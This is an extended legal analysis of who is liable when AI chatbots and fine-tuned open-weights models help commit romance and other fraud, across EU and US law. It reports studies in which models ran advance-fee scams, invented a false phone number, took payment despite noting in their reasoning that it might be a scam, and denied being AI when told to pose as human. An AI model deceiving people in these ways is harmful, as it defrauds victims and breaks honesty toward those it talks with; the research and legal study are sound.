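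Open weights also complicate the question of control. Under the directive, a manufacturer that "authorises or consents to" a modification has control over it, and can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose only after the product was released. An open-source licence permits anyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading of the directive, the developer has consented in advance to every fine-tune, including those it would find appalling.

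Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone else's component merely by making the connection technically possible or by not prohibiting it, which helps the developer somewhat. A licence goes further because it grants permission. Still, a court could reasonably decide that consent means agreeing to a particular change rather than letting strangers make any change. The directive is too new for any court to have ruled on the point.

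Some developers don't need this argument, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository isn't commercial in itself, but charging for the model or collecting users' personal data for most purposes is. EleutherAI was a group of volunteers when it released GPT-J, so it would probably have been exempt. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is less likely to be exempt, because free supply in the course of business also counts as commercial.

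A business that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is also liable for defects in the model. Under these rules, the seller of WormGPT would have been responsible for the whole product. Sellers like this use false names, so victims may seek compensation from the product's distributor instead. A commercial distributor can become liable if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

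### Is fraud a foreseeable use?

A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which is narrower than foreseeable misuse. According to the preamble, the phrase covers misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration, or the behaviour of children. A passage on the burden of proof refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Romance fraud is predictable but neither lawful nor reasonable, so it appears to fall outside both descriptions.

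A claimant could reply that courts must consider all the circumstances, and that software can be defective because it is easy to hack, even though hacking is a crime. The comparison is imperfect because easily hacked software fails to protect its user, while a persona app that writes love letters for a swindler does what its user asked. The claimant would therefore need to show that the public is entitled to expect some protection for the people who receive the letters.

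If the claimant proves that the product was defective and that the defect was a cause of the damage, the manufacturer can't have its liability reduced on the ground that the swindler was more to blame. The directive forbids a reduction when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The example in its preamble is someone who exploits a weakness in a product's security.

### Easier proof, but nothing for lost savings

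The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use.

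If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence. These rules could greatly help someone suing a chatbot company, since the company holds the training records and test results.

The woman in the dating-site scam still couldn't recover her savings under the directive, which covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble expressly excludes "pure economic loss", much as the American economic loss rule does. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

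Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. If the fraud left the woman with diagnosed depression, she could claim for her treatment and lost wages, but not for her savings. A stalking victim such as Doe would have a better claim if a doctor had diagnosed a psychological injury, because distress or a damaged reputation alone would not be enough.

The woman would have to sue for her savings under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The European Parliament split over the subject in October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provides a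 full set of rules. Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discuss the liability gap in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies.

### The AI Act's one-third test

The AI Act divides developers from fine-tuners differently, by placing duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health and security. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

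Under guidelines published in July 2025, a fine-tuner becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

An invented example shows how high that threshold is. A developer trains a model with 4 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × 4 billion × 25 trillion, or 6 × 10²³ operations. This is within the range PPC Land gives for the guidelines' reference models, 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. A fine-tuner then trains the model on 20,000 romantic conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times,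 for a total of 60 million tokens.

| | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 25 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 8.3 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | 33.3% |
| Fine-tune | 60 million | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00024% |

The fine-tuner would need about 139,000 times as much training to reach the threshold, yet users might already find the model completely changed. The original training taught it English, how people court each other and how a letter from an oil rig might sound. The fine-tune only has to teach it to use those abilities constantly and in one voice, and a few thousand consistent examples can be enough. Computing power, a rough measure of how much training a model has had, is therefore a poor measure of how its behaviour has changed.

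The Commission chose the test because a modification large enough to meet it usually involves a lot of new data and changes what the model can do, and the provider's duties mostly concern documentation and data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test now and that it may change its approach. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

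These duties might not have applied to WormGPT at all. EleutherAI trained GPT-J, the model WormGPT was reportedly built on, with roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations, well below the Commission's general threshold of 10²³ for treating a language model as general-purpose.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and apply only to the AI Act. A fine-tuner far below the guidelines' threshold can therefore still be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, because that status depends on what the product does and who sells it, not on computing power. Crossing the threshold would require the fine-tuner of an ordinary general-purpose model to document its changes and new training data, but the Act wouldn't give a scam victim a claim for compensation.

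### Component parts and altered machines in American law

American courts would have to adapt rules they developed for physical goods. Under the component-part doctrine in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A company that sells a sound valve isn't liable just because a customer builds a dangerous boiler around it.

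A developer that only publishes weights is in much the same position as the valve company. It would lose that protection if its engineers helped the fine-tuner create a character that never admits to being software. Megan Garcia's claim against Google, as an alleged supplier of a component of Character.AI, could have tested the doctrine, but the parties settled.

The second rule concerns changes made after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer does not have to design a machine that nobody can abuse, and that this one was not responsible for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, however foreseeable the alteration.

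Later decisions of the same court limited this protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, it held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety device. California gives manufacturers less protection than *Robinson* does, because a modification there is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

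An open model's refusals are a kind of safety guard. The developer would cite *Robinson* and argue that someone else removed the guard. The victim would cite *Lopez* and argue that the developer published the weights so that people could change the model. The victim's comparison is closer in one respect, because altering the model is an intended use of open weights, whereas cutting holes in the safety gate was not an intended use of the moulding machine in *Robinson*. A warning would achieve little, since the person who removes the refusals usually knows what they were for.

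### The AI LEAD Act and the Illinois shield

Congress could replace these state rules with a federal one. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals sue AI developers for careless design, poor warnings and defective products. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the economic loss rule would no longer block the scam victim's claim.

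The bill treats a company that substantially modifies an AI system as a developer, but a change isn't a "substantial modification" if the original developer authorised or reasonably anticipated it. An open-weights developer that permits fine-tuning would therefore struggle to use the modification as a defence. It couldn't use the defence at all if its own defective design contributed to the harm, because the defence covers only harm "solely caused" by the modification. The fine-tuner would also face liability as a developer, because the bill applies that term to anyone who designs an AI system and counts fine-tuning as part of design.

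The victim would still have to prove that the base developer had been careless or that its model was defective when released. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

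The bill hasn't made much progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk shows that two more senators cosponsored it in March 2026 but records no votes. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction. A bill introduced in February 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms". The main condition is that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Victims could then no longer rely on ordinary negligence or strict product liability. PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill concerns catastrophes, so it would not protect a company from a claim over a romance scam.

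Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The last action listed for it is its transfer to a Senate committee on 18 February, and there is no sign that it became law. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their models caused children serious harm. Illinois did enact another bill, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

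Texas already has a narrower shield. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging crime or self-harm. A company isn't liable under the law for someone else's prohibited use of its system. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so this provision doesn't protect a company against a victim's ordinary tort claim.

### Should developers answer for altered open weights?

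Releasing open weights makes modification foreseeable, because letting people adapt the model is one of the main reasons to release them. Since WormGPT, developers can also expect some adaptations to be criminal. The Commission's guidelines justify the one-third test for models with systemic risk partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should plan for the effects of smaller ones.

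In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over fine-tuned copies as well as the originals, unless the fine-tuning was itself very large and cost more than $10 million. The bill covered only catastrophic harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its approach has a practical advantage, because victims may be unable to find the person behind a cheap fine-tune, or that person may have no money, while the base developer is usually easy to identify. A developer also can't recall weights once people have copied them, which is a good reason to require more care before release.

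The fact that misuse was foreseeable doesn't show what the developer should have done differently. The developer has to take any useful precautions before release, so the fairest test is probably whether it could have taken one that would have survived inexpensive fine-tuning without making the model much worse for everyone else.

How liability is divided between developer and fine-tuner depends on the misuse. An image developer can leave sexual pictures out of the training data, so that anyone who wants a nudification tool must collect them and train the model on them. That won't stop a determined person, but it may stop many others, so a developer that skipped this precaution could reasonably share liability for the results. Romance fraud is different because a model that never learned to write a convincing love letter couldn't help a novelist either. The developer can add refusals later,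 but these are much easier for a fine-tuner to remove than missing training data is to replace.

The base developer of the model in the dating-site scam should therefore not be liable merely because it published the weights. But if it had kept working with the fine-tuner, for instance by helping to train the character for a share of the app's revenue, it would have taken part in making the finished product, and the component-part doctrine would no longer protect it.

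## Applying the tests to three conversational products

A developer's duty depends partly on the misuse it can expect. AI companies have published much of the evidence on fraud themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people, apparently connected with an operation in Cambodia, who used the company's models to translate and write messages for romance scams. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same name describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot. An August 2025 report from Anthropic describes a romance scam bot on Telegram that had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised the company's model, Claude, for its emotional intelligence.

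Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger operation, in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who bought extra messages with in-app coins. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI characters, to take video calls and make the apps look genuine.

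Scammers describe the same habits. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Few large developers could now credibly tell a court that they did not foresee romance fraud.

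### Two experiments with scam chatbots

Gressel and colleagues also tested how well software wins trust. Twenty-two volunteers spent a week messaging two partners, believing both to be people. One was a university employee with six hours' training, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which added typing mistakes and delays to its messages. Both followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install it, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the program more.

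The sample was small, and the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, which a scammer could not require. The two partners also recommended different apps, and nobody risked any money. The result is good evidence that software can win a stranger's trust, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how many people would hand over their savings.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether current models would carry out a scam. Ten models each played someone giving away garden furniture online, with instructions to get the buyer to pay a delivery fee in advance. The instructions discouraged collection in person but never used the word "scam". The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). The buyers were also software, instructed to want the furniture, so the figure measures the models' willingness to run the scam and is weak evidence of how easily people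 would fall for it.

The differences between the models could matter in court. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually kept talking but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave the most suspicious buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and got the money in all 16, although its instructions contained no number. A claimant alleging that a chatbot's design was defective could cite Grok and Claude as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

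### Knowing which users are swindlers

Identifying which users are deceiving people is much harder for a developer than knowing that some are. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations from the early stages of romance scams and ran them through safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the filters correctly identified any of the scams. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.6% of a set of tax scams, which use urgent and threatening language, but the early stages of a romance scam consist mostly of friendly conversation.

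Anthropic had the same difficulty with the dating apps. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". OpenAI began investigating another Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A developer may therefore learn who the swindlers are only by connecting many accounts or from an outsider. The companies choose which cases to publish, so their reports can't show how many swindlers they miss.

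*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) finds that courts in defamation and copyright cases have generally required knowledge of a specific falsehood or infringement. A company may be liable if it keeps producing a particular false statement after learning about it, but may not be if it knows only that its model makes mistakes.

A model's reasoning complicates the distinction. In 472 of Squire's conversations, the model playing the seller indicated, usually in private reasoning, that the arrangement might be a scam, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. Anthropic also found a few exchanges in which Claude noted the harm to a user in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply.

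This reasoning doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew about the scam. But if the company stores it, a court would face the question the FTC left open in Rytr's case, whether a company has reason to know what it could find in its own records. The claimant's argument would be stronger if the company already searched its models' reasoning for other kinds of abuse.

### An assistant, a dating app and a scam model

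The tests in the earlier cases are easier to compare on fixed facts. Suppose that three sellers offer the following products:

- The assistant is a general chatbot that its developer runs on its own servers. The developer's terms forbid fraud, the model refuses obvious requests for help with it, and staff close the accounts of swindlers they catch.
- The dating app uses a model that a fine-tuner has trained to pass as human. Customers paste in messages from their matches and copy out the replies. The home page promises, "Your matches will never know."
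- The scam model is an open-weights model that an anonymous seller has trained on successful scam letters. He sells it as a download on a fraud forum and promises buyers that it will get victims to pay.

At first, nobody at the assistant's or the dating app's company knows about any particular swindler.

### Does the dating app's customer do anything unlawful?

Inducement and aiding and abetting both require a wrong by the user, and many of the dating app's customers may not commit one. For example, a man might use his own name and photograph but let the app write his jokes. He misleads his matches about how funny he is, but no more than if a friend had written the jokes for him.

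To win a claim for deceit, a match would have to show that she relied on a lie and suffered a loss that the law recognises, and a disappointing dinner probably would not count as one. Many American states have abolished lawsuits for seduction and broken promises to marry, which suggests that judges would be reluctant to award damages for romantic disappointment.

The answer changes if the customer poses as a widowed engineer and asks for money, because that is fraud. If he uses a real person's name and face, that person may have a claim against him. If he keeps messaging a woman after she tells him to stop, he may be guilty of harassment. The app functions in much the same way in all these cases, and the customer's conduct determines whether there is a wrong that the company could have assisted.

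The studio in Anthropic's report, by contrast, deceived its own paying customers about whom they were talking to, so they could sue it for its own conduct. Secondary liability would matter only for the companies that supplied the studio, including Anthropic. A claim that Anthropic knowingly assisted the studio would probably fail, because the studio reached Claude through resellers that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and Anthropic banned the accounts once it identified the network.

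### How the products fare under each test

The answers in the table are for a case in which a customer has used the product to defraud someone. "Settled" means the test leaves little doubt on these facts, "likely" means one answer is clearly better although a court could disagree, and "unknown" means both sides have a good argument.

The rows on inducement and tailored service show how those rules would apply if a judge borrowed them from copyright law. The "primarily useful" row applies a hypothetical law on software for deceiving people, modelled on the federal ban on secret listening devices.

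| Test | Assistant | Dating app | Scam model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inducement | Not liable (settled) | Not liable (likely) | Liable (settled) |
| Tailored service | Not liable (settled) | Not liable (likely) | Unknown |
| Aiding and abetting | Not liable (likely) | Not liable (likely) | Liable (likely) |
| "Primarily useful" for deception | Not liable (settled) | Unknown | Liable (likely) |
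| Means and instrumentalities | Not liable (likely) | Unknown | Liable (likely) |
| Design defect, lost savings | Not liable (likely) | Not liable (likely) | Not liable (likely) |
| Design defect, physical or psychiatric injury | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The assistant's developer has the strongest defence of the three on every test except design. It has not encouraged anyone to commit fraud, and its product has many lawful uses. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* interprets the Cox decision as protecting general AI tools unless their providers steer them towards infringement. The defence against aiding and abetting is slightly less certain because the assistant writes the lies itself.

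The dating app does better than expected on the inducement and tailored service tests. Helping a shy man with his messages is usually lawful, even if his matches would object, so the app has a substantial lawful use. Its slogan encourages customers to hide the software, but not to take anyone's money.

Under a law on software "primarily useful" for deception, much would depend on how the legislature defined deception. If it included hiding who wrote a message, the app would almost certainly be illegal, since its training and advertising both serve that purpose. If the law covered only deception for money, a prosecutor would have to show that fraud was the app's main use, and the company's best defence would be to point to its shy customers. The wider definition would also ban a good deal of software that people use out of harmless vanity.

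The FTC's means-and-instrumentalities theory raises a similar difficulty. A deceptive practice normally misleads consumers about something that affects their choices, usually what they buy, but a match is choosing whom to meet, and the customer isn't selling her anything. The current FTC, which cancelled its order against Rytr, would probably also point to the app's honest uses. A future FTC could answer that, unlike Rytr's review feature, the app comes with a promise that the recipient won't learn the truth. A state attorney general might try the same argument under a state consumer protection law.

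Liability for a tailored service is doubtful for the scam model, even though it is the most plainly wrongful of the three products, because a model trained on scam letters can also write dialogue for a novel or sample letters for a course on fraud. Those uses could defeat a claim on this ground if the test covers only what the product is capable of, but probably not if it also covers how people would realistically use this version. A claimant could avoid the problem by relying on inducement, since the seller advertises the model to criminals for use in crime.

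Aiding and abetting is harder to prove because the seller probably knows nothing about his buyers' victims. *Taamneh* allows liability for help so systematic that it assists everything a criminal enterprise does, but one anonymous download may not meet that standard. Henderson and colleagues think that people who fine-tune models for explicitly harmful purposes could be liable if claimants can prove their state of mind. The forum advertisement would supply much of that proof, as would any private advice to buyers about handling a reluctant victim.

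A victim who has lost only money probably can't bring a design defect claim against any of the three sellers. The economic loss rule applies however harmful the product is, so the scam model's victim would do better to sue its seller for taking part in the fraud. If the fraud made her ill, she could try a design defect claim for the illness, but a court would first have to decide whether the software was a product.

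A safer design is also easier to describe for some scams than for others. In Squire's experiment, a model could protect the buyer by accepting payment on delivery. A love letter contains no sign of a scam until somebody asks for money, and by then a human scammer may have taken over because, according to Gressel and colleagues, scam operations hand victims to senior staff at that stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* raises the general problem that a chatbot's output depends on both its design and the user's input, which makes it hard to say when a duty to design safely becomes liability for someone else's conduct.

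### Changing the slogan

If the dating app replaced its promise with "Find the right words", the already weak case for inducement would almost disappear, and the FTC would lose its main reason for treating the app as worse than any other writing tool. The outcome under the imagined "primarily useful" law would hardly change, though, because the model would still deny being software. A claimant could also still use the old slogan to show what the company intended when it built the app.

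A worse slogan would change more of the answers. If the company advertised that the app could get matches to pay the customer's bills, inducement would become likely, and so would aiding and abetting if a customer then committed fraud. The tailored-service answer should stay the same, since the software could still help the shy man. A court might well treat the two versions of the app differently despite their identical code.

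### Ignoring a complaint

Suppose the original slogan stays, and a victim's daughter sends the company a customer's name, copies of his messages and proof of a bank transfer. An employee checks the customer's account, confirms the fraud and leaves the account open. An aiding and abetting claim over the letters the app writes after that is at least arguable, where before it was unlikely, because the company now knows which customer it is helping to commit fraud. The FTC's theory also becomes a serious threat, since it covers a supplier that knows how a particular customer will use its product.

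Inducement doesn't change, because under *Cox* even detailed knowledge isn't encouragement. Tailored service doesn't change either.

The same complaint would affect the assistant's developer in much the same way. Once a company has confirmed that a particular customer is a swindler, it matters less whether its model is general or narrow. The complaint would affect the scam model's seller less, because his advertisement already shows his intent and he can't take back a file that the buyer has downloaded.

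If nobody reads the complaint, the result is less clear. Just Security explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove a mental state through wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's test, which Henderson and colleagues quote, the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company with a long queue of unread complaints probably doesn't meet that test, but one that tells staff never to open messages about fraud because it expects them to be true probably does.

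Before the *Cox* decision, the National Law Review warned AI companies that repeated complaints and internal figures could make it hard to deny knowledge, and that inaction could look like a decision. The warning still makes sense for fraud claims, although knowledge now matters much less in copyright cases. Whether a company must look for fraud before anyone complains is still an open question. The Center for Assurance Research and Engineering at George Mason University treats the duty to identify likely misuse as a core issue in chatbot litigation, and considers Florida particularly aggressive in seeking to hold chatbot providers liable.

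### Adding a disclosure label

A label helps only if the person who might be misled sees it. If the dating app told its customers that software writes the replies, the test results would stay the same, because customers already know this and their matches would never see the notice. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue that in defamation, a disclaimer matters only if it makes the reader understand that the text may be untrue.

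The match would see a label inside each message, but a customer who copies the text by hand can delete it. It would work better if the app sent the messages itself, with a label the customer couldn't remove. The app would then stop hiding who wrote the messages, and it would no longer be "primarily useful" for that purpose. The FTC would also have little left to object to. A labelled message could still contain a lie about a hospital bill, so the label wouldn't protect a company that knew about the fraud.

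How messages are sent may also matter in Europe. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An app that sends messages to a customer's matches on its own seems to fall within this rule, but one whose customers copy the text by hand arguably interacts only with the customers.

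The company couldn't rely on the model to disclose that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as human, then asked them five versions of the question "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. The models never disclosed it. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that an effective label should come from the surrounding software, where an instruction to the model can't remove it.

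In a design case, a company that added the label could cite it as evidence that it had taken care, and a claimant suing a competitor that hadn't added one could cite it as evidence that a safer design was feasible. If a company tested the label and dropped it because fewer people subscribed, a document recording that decision would be unusually helpful to a claimant.

### The case for requiring intent

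Scholars disagree about which of these facts should matter most. If the law required intent, only the scam model's seller would be at much risk before any complaint arrived. Tone, the free-speech advocate, argues that a developer with huge numbers of users can't track everything it would need to predict what each of them will do. In his view, even repeated warnings don't show that the developer intended the harm, and a company that merely did too little hasn't aided anyone.

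This position has advantages. Honest developers could predict whether they would be liable, the shy man could keep his app, and claimants could not turn every clever fraud into a suit against the company whose software wrote the words. But it gives a company reason not to find out what its customers are doing.

Henderson and colleagues identified this problem in 2023. They concluded that *Rice* and *Taamneh* together would probably rule out aiding-and-abetting liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases", and worried that developers might respond by not examining their models' output. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Henderson adds that Section 230 may have a similar effect, because a company that shapes its model's answers is less likely to keep the statute's protection.

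### Judging the design instead

Henderson and colleagues would decide liability for defamation by AI without looking for a state of mind. The developer would be liable only if it hadn't used standard practices to reduce the risk of false statements, and following agreed best practices would protect it from liability (a "safe harbour"). Those practices might include a way for people to report persistent errors. The proposal covers false statements about people, so it would have to be extended to apply to fraud.

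Anderson (2026) makes a similar proposal for copyright in a student note in an NYU law journal. A developer's liability would depend on whether it had a reasonable alternative to its design or its procedures. A court could ask whether the developer had tested the model for abuse, filtered requests and answers, and cut off repeat infringers. Under Anderson's proposal, even refusing to allow outside research could count against the developer. Soon afterwards, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* ruled out most of this for secondary copyright liability, but a state court could still use the idea in a negligence case.

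This approach suits the dating app better than an intent requirement does. A court could ask why the app has no label, why it never checks whether a customer is asking many matches for money, and what happens to complaints, without having to decide whether the founders wanted swindlers to use it.

A safe harbour for developers who install "standard" filters is weak because those filters can fail. In 2025 a developer could have installed the best-known ones and still caught none of the romance scams in Gressel and colleagues' test, so the safe harbour would have protected the company without protecting anyone else. Judges or regulators would have to update the required practices as evidence came in, and they would probably have to include checks across many accounts, since single conversations reveal so little. Such checks would mean more surveillance of honest users, which is a real drawback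 in an app full of private messages.

### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law holds people liable for harm even if they were careful. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main faults in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he also discusses compulsory insurance for companies that train and deploy advanced systems.

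Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes, so it would be unfair to treat his work as a plan for dating apps. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he separates deliberate misuse from other harms and asks how model developers, app makers and users should share responsibility for it. His emphasis on people outside the transaction does fit romance fraud, where the company collects the swindler's subscription fee and a woman who never agreed to the arrangement loses her savings.

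The comparison with dynamite fits less well. Rubble from blasting can hit a neighbour even when everyone is careful and means no harm, but a romance scam requires a swindler. Strict liability would also make the assistant's developer pay for frauds it had no practical way to detect. The developer could pass that cost on to all its subscribers, as an insurer would, or make the assistant refuse to write love letters.

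Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because he expects strict liability to make developers withhold useful functions in this way. He and two co-authors also argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem of advanced AI more directly.

Strict liability has a clear advantage over an intent requirement because ignorance is no defence. A developer that expects to pay for every proven fraud has a reason to look for swindlers. But it also has a reason not to look, since what it finds may help victims connect their losses to its model. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules can fully solve this problem.

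As a middle course, Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a victim's case reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless if the model acted much as a human criminal would. Kimi's invented phone numbers are a useful test of this proposal. The instructions told the model to obtain payment but gave it no false identity, and it supplied one to overcome the buyer's doubts. A developer would argue that the person who wrote the instructions was running the scam and the model only helped. The victim could reply that the lie that persuaded her came from the model alone.

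His proposal would do less for a person deceived with the dating app's help. The customer chose the false identity, and the app stayed in character, as its maker had promised. Unless the app generated a falsehood of its own, the victim would have to show that a reasonable company would have designed the app differently or stopped serving the customer.
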